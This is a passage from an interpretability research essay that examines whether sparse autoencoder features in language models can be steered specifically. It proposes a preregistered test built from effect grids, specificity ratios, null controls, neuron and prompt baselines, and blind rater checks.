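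In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active when the true feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. In the good SAE, 2 of 22 were inert in this way. The 17 of 22 is the source of the figure in Bal's summary, which says that up to 77% of features that met the usual standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.9, were inert. Most matches in the poor SAE had not met that standard. In a second, more carefully controlled run, among only the matches that met it, 3 of 18 were inert in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one.

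The two failures in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999. In both cases, the toy model had stored two true features in opposite directions along the same line. The SAE learned one feature for the line, and since SAE activations can't be negative, that feature was active for only one of the two. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so it matched the same SAE feature to both.

Suppose the line carries "hot" in one direction and "cold" in the other, and the SAE feature is active only on "hot". Ablating the feature on a text about cold does nothing, but subtracting its decoder direction pushes the model towards "cold". The feature would therefore be useless for detecting or ablating "cold" but excellent for steering towards it. In Bal's good SAE, steering backwards in this way moved the intended output 203 and 310 times as much as the others on average.

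These cases are easy to avoid, because keeping the sign when matching would have exposed them at once. But they show that ablation and steering can give opposite results for the same direction, which helps explain why so many features in the null-control study passed one test and failed the other.

Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts with hand-written examples. Only seven concepts had a match, even at a much lower cosine threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matches was inert. With so few matches, the true rate of inert matches could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The matching also looked doubtful, because one SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Ablating a matched feature typically moved the concept's own words only 1.6 times as much as other concepts' words, compared with 134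 times in the good toy SAE.

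## How to test the claim

Most steering studies test only one or two parts of the claim. *AxBench* compares single features with other methods, but it doesn't check whether steering towards one concept also brings in another. Anthropic's grid of 29 features includes that check, but it has no features that should have no effect. Researchers could build a fuller test mostly from existing parts. Mainly, they would also need to decide, before steering any feature, which results would count against the claim.

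### An evaluation to build on

The evaluation by Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* is a good starting point for testing the steering itself. They chose ten topics that are easy to spot in a text, such as coffee, chess, snow and San Francisco, and wrote 210 open-ended prompts that could lead to any of them, for example "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". They avoided questions with one right answer, such as integrals, because nobody would expect the answer to mention an unrelated topic. They counted an edit as successful if the topic's word appeared in the next 30 tokens, and used a model to rate how coherent the text was.

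To compare methods that use different units, they measured the size of every edit in the same way:

size = ‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖

The size of an edit is the length of the change divided by the length of the original activation. The study's SAE edits dropped the reconstruction error, so in Gemma 2 2B an SAE edit already had a size of 0.38 before any feature was turned up. This partly explains the finding that SAEs need larger edits than some other methods. A new test should keep the reconstruction error in the edited activation.

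Prompting did better than every edit to the activations. The most successful edit was generally the logit lens, which pushes the activation in a direction that makes the model's last step favour a chosen token. The success measure suits this method unusually well because it checks for the same word that the edit promotes. The measure also counts some odd answers as successes, such as Gemma's answer, with a "yoga" feature turned up, that the coolest wildlife it had ever spotted was "a yoga class in a tree".

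Bhalla and colleagues checked the coherence judge against people, who rated 100 outputs per model without knowing where they came from. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model. They also tried perplexity, which measures how badly another language model predicts the text, and found it misleading because endless repetition is easy to predict. Both the human check and the caution about perplexity are worth keeping. However, the evaluation has no null controls, and coherence is its only measure of side effects. Bhalla and colleagues describe it as a kind of upper bound, since they picked topics on which steering should be easy.

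### Decisions to make before steering

The researchers should publish a plan that names the properties, the measure for each, the candidate features, the rule for choosing the steering strength, and the thresholds for success.

The claim is about features in general, so the test should use a random sample of them. Forty would be a reasonable number, drawn from all the features whose labels name something that people or software can recognise in an answer. A hand-picked set could only show that steering works for some features, which is already known from the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

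Finding features, tuning the edits and judging the results each need their own data, preferably from different sources. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a physics model, also labels features by how far they have been tested, with fixed rules for when each label applies. A feature is a "candidate" after the search, a "validated" read-out after it passes tests on new data against matched controls, and "causal" only after an intervention succeeds. These labels make it harder to call something "the baseball feature" after the search and forget that two steps remain.

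The labels can be tested without steering. A language model reads each label and predicts whether the feature is active on passages from a new source. Half of the passages activate the feature, and the other half, which do not, include hard negatives. Another set of passages, written to fit the label, shows how often the feature stays inactive when it should be active.

The plan should also specify several styles of prompt, because the same edit can appear to have a large or small effect depending on the wording. Lamsiyah and colleagues reproduce results for an edit that amplifies a group of sentiment features in Gemma 2 2B. The edit raised the F1 score on film reviews from 45 to 82 with one prompt template, and from 86 to 89 with another. The second template left less room for improvement, but that may not explain the whole difference.

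To choose the steering strength λ, the tester could increase it in fixed steps on the tuning prompts until the labelled property has risen by a set amount, stopping early if more than 10% of the answers become incoherent. If the property never rises that far, the tester records a failure. The final test uses the chosen strength on new prompts.

A steering test should also report results at strengths other than the one that produces the expected property. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths is used. Two other directions each steer towards their own task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the directions to behave this way, so they don't show that SAE features do the same, but they show that a label can be right at one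 strength and wrong at another. Publishing only the strength at which a "baseball" feature produces text about baseball would hide any strengths at which the label is wrong.

### The effect grid

The main result is a grid like Anthropic's, with features as rows and properties as columns. Let m(j, k) be the average of property k over the test answers with feature j steered, and m(0, k) the average without steering. The entry is

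E(j, k) = (m(j, k) − m(0, k)) / σ_k

where σ_k is the standard deviation of property k, which puts all the columns on a common scale.

The measured size of an edit's effect depends on which texts are used to compute σ_k. Suppose 1% of a model's ordinary answers mention baseball. A yes-or-no property with a rate of p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.1 here, so a rise from 1% to 11% would count as a full standard deviation. If half the answers had the property, the standard deviation would be 0.5, and the same ten-point rise would count as only 0.2 standard deviations. The property an experimenter wants to add is usually rare, so computing σ_k from ordinary answers would make almost every edit look better than it is. A reference set in which half the texts have the property gives a fairer σ_k.

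If t is the labelled property, the specificity ratio for feature j is

R_j = E(j, t) / average of |E(j, k)| over all other properties k

It is negative if steering moves the labelled property in the wrong direction. In the toy model, Bal similarly compared the drop in the target with the average absolute change in everything else.

Random error limits how high the ratio can go. With 200 answers per condition, and properties that vary as much as they do in the reference set, each entry has a typical error of √(2/200) = 0.1. The average absolute side effect would be about 0.08 even if steering changed nothing else, so a perfectly specific feature with an on-target effect of 1 would score about 12.5. Comparing two runs of the unsteered model would show how much of the apparent side effects is noise.

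An average can also hide that an edit has different effects in different contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) raises the possibility that a feature contributes something coherent without promoting the same tokens each time, and the question of whether an edit's effects follow a repeatable pattern across contexts. For each entry, the researchers should therefore also report the share of prompts on which the property moved in the same direction as the average.

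### A worked example

All the numbers in this grid are invented. The on-target effects are in bold.

| Feature | Baseball | Legal terms | Formality | Factual accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "baseball" | **+1.6** | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 8.0 |
| "legal terms" | 0.0 | **+1.5** | +1.2 | −0.3 | 3.0 |
| "formal writing" | −0.1 | +0.6 | **+0.2** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The "baseball" feature does roughly what its label suggests. Its average side effect is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2, and its intended effect of 1.6 is 1.6/0.2 = 8 times as large. The "legal terms" feature is nearly as strong but makes the text much more formal. The "formal writing" feature fails the test, and a developer who wanted formal text would do better with "legal terms".

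The average on-target effect is 1.1 and the median ratio is 3. These figures have to include the failed feature, "formal writing", because dropping it would raise them to 1.55 and 5.5 and make the dictionary look much better than it is.

Researchers can easily inflate the ratio by adding properties that steering doesn't affect. Adding ten that have nothing to do with law, and that don't change, would raise the score of "legal terms" from 3 to 13. The researchers should therefore also report the largest side effect, which stays at 1.2 however many irrelevant properties they add. But when many properties are measured, noise makes the largest side effect look bigger than it is. With 40 unaffected properties and an error of 0.1 each, it would be about 0.25 instead of zero.

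### Asking people to guess the property

Raters asked to score baseball content will look for baseball, so a blind test doesn't tell them which property was steered. They see pairs of answers to the same prompts, one steered and one not, and pick which of eight listed properties changed. One option is the steered feature's label and the other seven are labels chosen at random from other features in the study, so someone who guesses will be right one time in eight.

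With 40 features, raters who guessed would get about five right on average, and ten or more right only about 2% of the time. Ten correct answers would therefore be good evidence that the labels contain some information about what steering does. But raters would still have missed the property for three-quarters of the features, so beating chance is only a minimum requirement.

A second round should use harder lists, with closely related options such as cricket, softball, sport in general and American culture for "baseball". Raters may prefer some options to others, so guesses may not be right one time in eight. Showing other raters the same lists with two unsteered answers would give the real guessing rate. The raters should also write down anything else they notice, since the grid contains only properties that somebody thought of in advance.

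### What to compare the feature with

Some comparisons are null controls, which should have little effect on the labelled property. The rest are alternatives that might do the job better.

| Comparison | What it rules out if the feature does better |
|---|---|
| Random direction, same length of edit | Any push of this size has the effect |
| Feature that is active equally often | Any similarly active feature in the dictionary has the effect |
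| Feature with the most similar decoder direction | The label is too narrow, as when "baseball" is really "sport" |
| Single neuron | The model's own parts work as well without an SAE |
| Difference-in-means | Labelled examples give a direction that works as well |
| Multi-feature edit | The property needs several features |
| Prompt | Asking the model works as well |

Researchers also need to set the rules for choosing controls before running the tests. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* did this when it studied a group of three features that sometimes made the model write placeholder text when pushed strongly in the negative direction. Each comparison group also had three features. It had to be active on the same kind of prompt, favour neither side of the original contrast, and have almost the same total length as the original group. The original group produced placeholders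 in 7 of 72 answers. One comparison group never produced any, although 54% of its answers were degenerate, compared with 4% for the original group. In this case, the specific effect was clearly separate from general damage, which a single quality score would not have shown.

The neighbouring feature is the hardest null control to interpret. If steering "softball" also makes the model write about baseball, the two features may share a property that neither label describes, or their decoder directions may overlap. In either case, the label "baseball" is more specific than the edit.

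### The case for including a neuron

Steering with a neuron works like steering with an SAE feature, except that the experimenter adds a multiple of the neuron's fixed vector instead of a decoder direction and doesn't need to train a dictionary. For a long time, this seemed hardly worth trying. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

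Using newer tools and a newer model, Cammarata recently estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function and another 7% or so have two related ones. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single function. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* but also responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

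Tigges and colleagues tested neuron descriptions with a method closer to the test proposed here. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The figure would probably be lower if the random text were replaced with passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the neuron. They also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which is hard to do with a bad description.

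The most relevant evidence for steering comes from Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons steered about as well as trained methods. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so an experimenter could try a neuron's vector at the SAE feature's layer even if the neuron is in a different layer.

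*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for studying how models compute their answers. If a neuron can match an SAE feature at both explaining and steering a property, training an SAE for that property is hard to justify.

A readable neuron may still contribute very little to a model's predictions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The need for so many neurons matters more for explanation than for steering, because an experimenter can amplify one neuron far beyond its normal range. inneratom-ai also plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

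A fair comparison must put equal effort into finding the neuron and the feature, since an SAE may have several times as many features as a layer has neurons. It should also use the search data to choose whether to push an activation up or down, because the neuron that promotes "John" does so only when its activation is negative.

### Matching the effects and counting the features

Null controls should match the length of the feature's edit, and the alternatives should match its on-target effect. Comparing ratios of on-target effect to side effect does not remove the need for matching, because side effects often grow faster than the intended effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the "legal terms" feature raises legal content by 1.5 with an average side effect of 0.5, while a prompt raises it by 1.0 with a side effect of 0.3. The prompt looks slightly more specific, with a ratio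 of 3.3 against 3. But if a weaker setting of the feature also raises legal content by 1.0, with a side effect of 0.25, its ratio is 4, which makes it more specific than the prompt.

Some edits will never reach an on-target effect of 1.0 at any usable strength, and leaving them out would repeat the mistake of dropping "formal writing". The researchers therefore also run the comparison in reverse. They allow every method the same average side effect, say 0.3, and record the largest on-target effect it achieves within that limit. A useless feature then scores about zero and stays in the average.

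The sample size is the number of features. If researchers steer 40 features on 200 prompts each, they collect 8,000 steered answers, but they can learn little from them about features they didn't sample. Suppose the standard deviation of the measured on-target effects across features is 0.8. The standard error of their average is then 0.8/√40, or about 0.13. Treating the 8,000 steered and 8,000 unsteered answers as independent would give √(2/8000), or about 0.016, which is eight times too small. Using more prompts would make each feature's score more precise but would hardly help test the claim about features in general.

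Each method should be tested on the same 40 properties so that the methods can be compared property by property. If the difference in side effects between steering with a feature and steering with a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.3 across properties, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.05. Its 95% interval then extends roughly 0.09 either way, so the test could detect an average difference of about 0.1 but not one much smaller.

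### How strong the evidence would be

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence separately for each kind of claim. They consider a few selected examples weak evidence that a feature controls a property. An improvement over a baseline is moderate evidence if researchers also check other capabilities. Stronger evidence requires matched baselines, matched ways of choosing features, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence. On this scale, the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration is weak evidence of control, and success in the test described here would meet most of the requirements for the top grade. To cover persistence, researchers could check whether the effect lasts through a long conversation.

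The same steering success would be only moderate evidence that the unedited model uses the feature. The top grade for that claim also requires testing other ways the model could produce the property, and no amount of steering data can replace those tests.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that a failed off-target test can weaken the case for specificity while leaving the on-target effect intact. Each part of the claim should therefore be judged separately, because an overall score would allow a strong result on one part to hide a failure on another.

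### Where experts could disagree

The thresholds below are proposals, and the right values depend on the use. A side effect of 0.3 on factual accuracy might be fine in a demo about a bridge but unacceptable in a medical assistant. Someone who cares about rare harms would look at the largest side effect instead of the average.

Experts could also disagree about what counts as a side effect. Legal writing is formal, so it might be more surprising if a feature added legal terms without making the text more formal. Prompting the model to use legal terms gives a rough baseline. If the prompt raises formality by 1.0 and the feature raises it by 1.2, only the extra 0.2 needs an explanation specific to steering. Critics could reply that steering a feature was supposed to be more precise than prompting, and I think that objection is reasonable, given how researchers have presented the method.

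People will also disagree about which properties to measure, because any feature looks specific when the list is short or favors the claim. One remedy is to let a group that expects the claim to fail choose half of the properties.

Defenders of SAEs may object to drawing features at random, since no sensible developer would use a feature without trying it first, and selecting features by output score improved the average in some experiments. The researchers could answer this by running a second version of the test, which starts from a list of properties and uses a fixed rule to pick the best feature for each. If the rule yields no usable feature for a property, that would count as a failure. The first version tests whether labels can be trusted, and the second tests whether the dictionary is useful to someone willing to search it. Results that fall between the two columns below would leave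 that part of the claim undecided.

| Part of the claim | Results that would support it | Results that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The label predicts when the feature is active | For the median feature, predictions are right on at least 80% of new passages, half of them inactive and including hard negatives, and the feature is active on most passages written to fit the label | Predictions are right on 60% or less, where guessing gives 50%, or most features stay inactive on most passages written to fit their labels |
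| Steering changes the labelled property | The average on-target effect is at least 0.5 with failures included, clearly above every null control, and raters identify the property for at least half of the features | The average effect is no larger than that of the null controls, or raters do no better than guessing |
| Steering changes little else | At an on-target effect of 1, the largest side effect is below 0.5 for most features, and the median ratio is at least as high as a prompt's | For most features, some side effect is as large as the on-target effect, or fewer than half ever reach an on-target effect of 1 without general damage |
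| One feature does as well as the alternatives | At equal on-target effect, average side effects are at most 0.1 above those of the best alternative, and the feature reaches the target for as many properties | A neuron, difference-in-means, a multi-feature edit or a prompt reaches the target for clearly more properties, or has side effects lower by clearly more than 0.1 |
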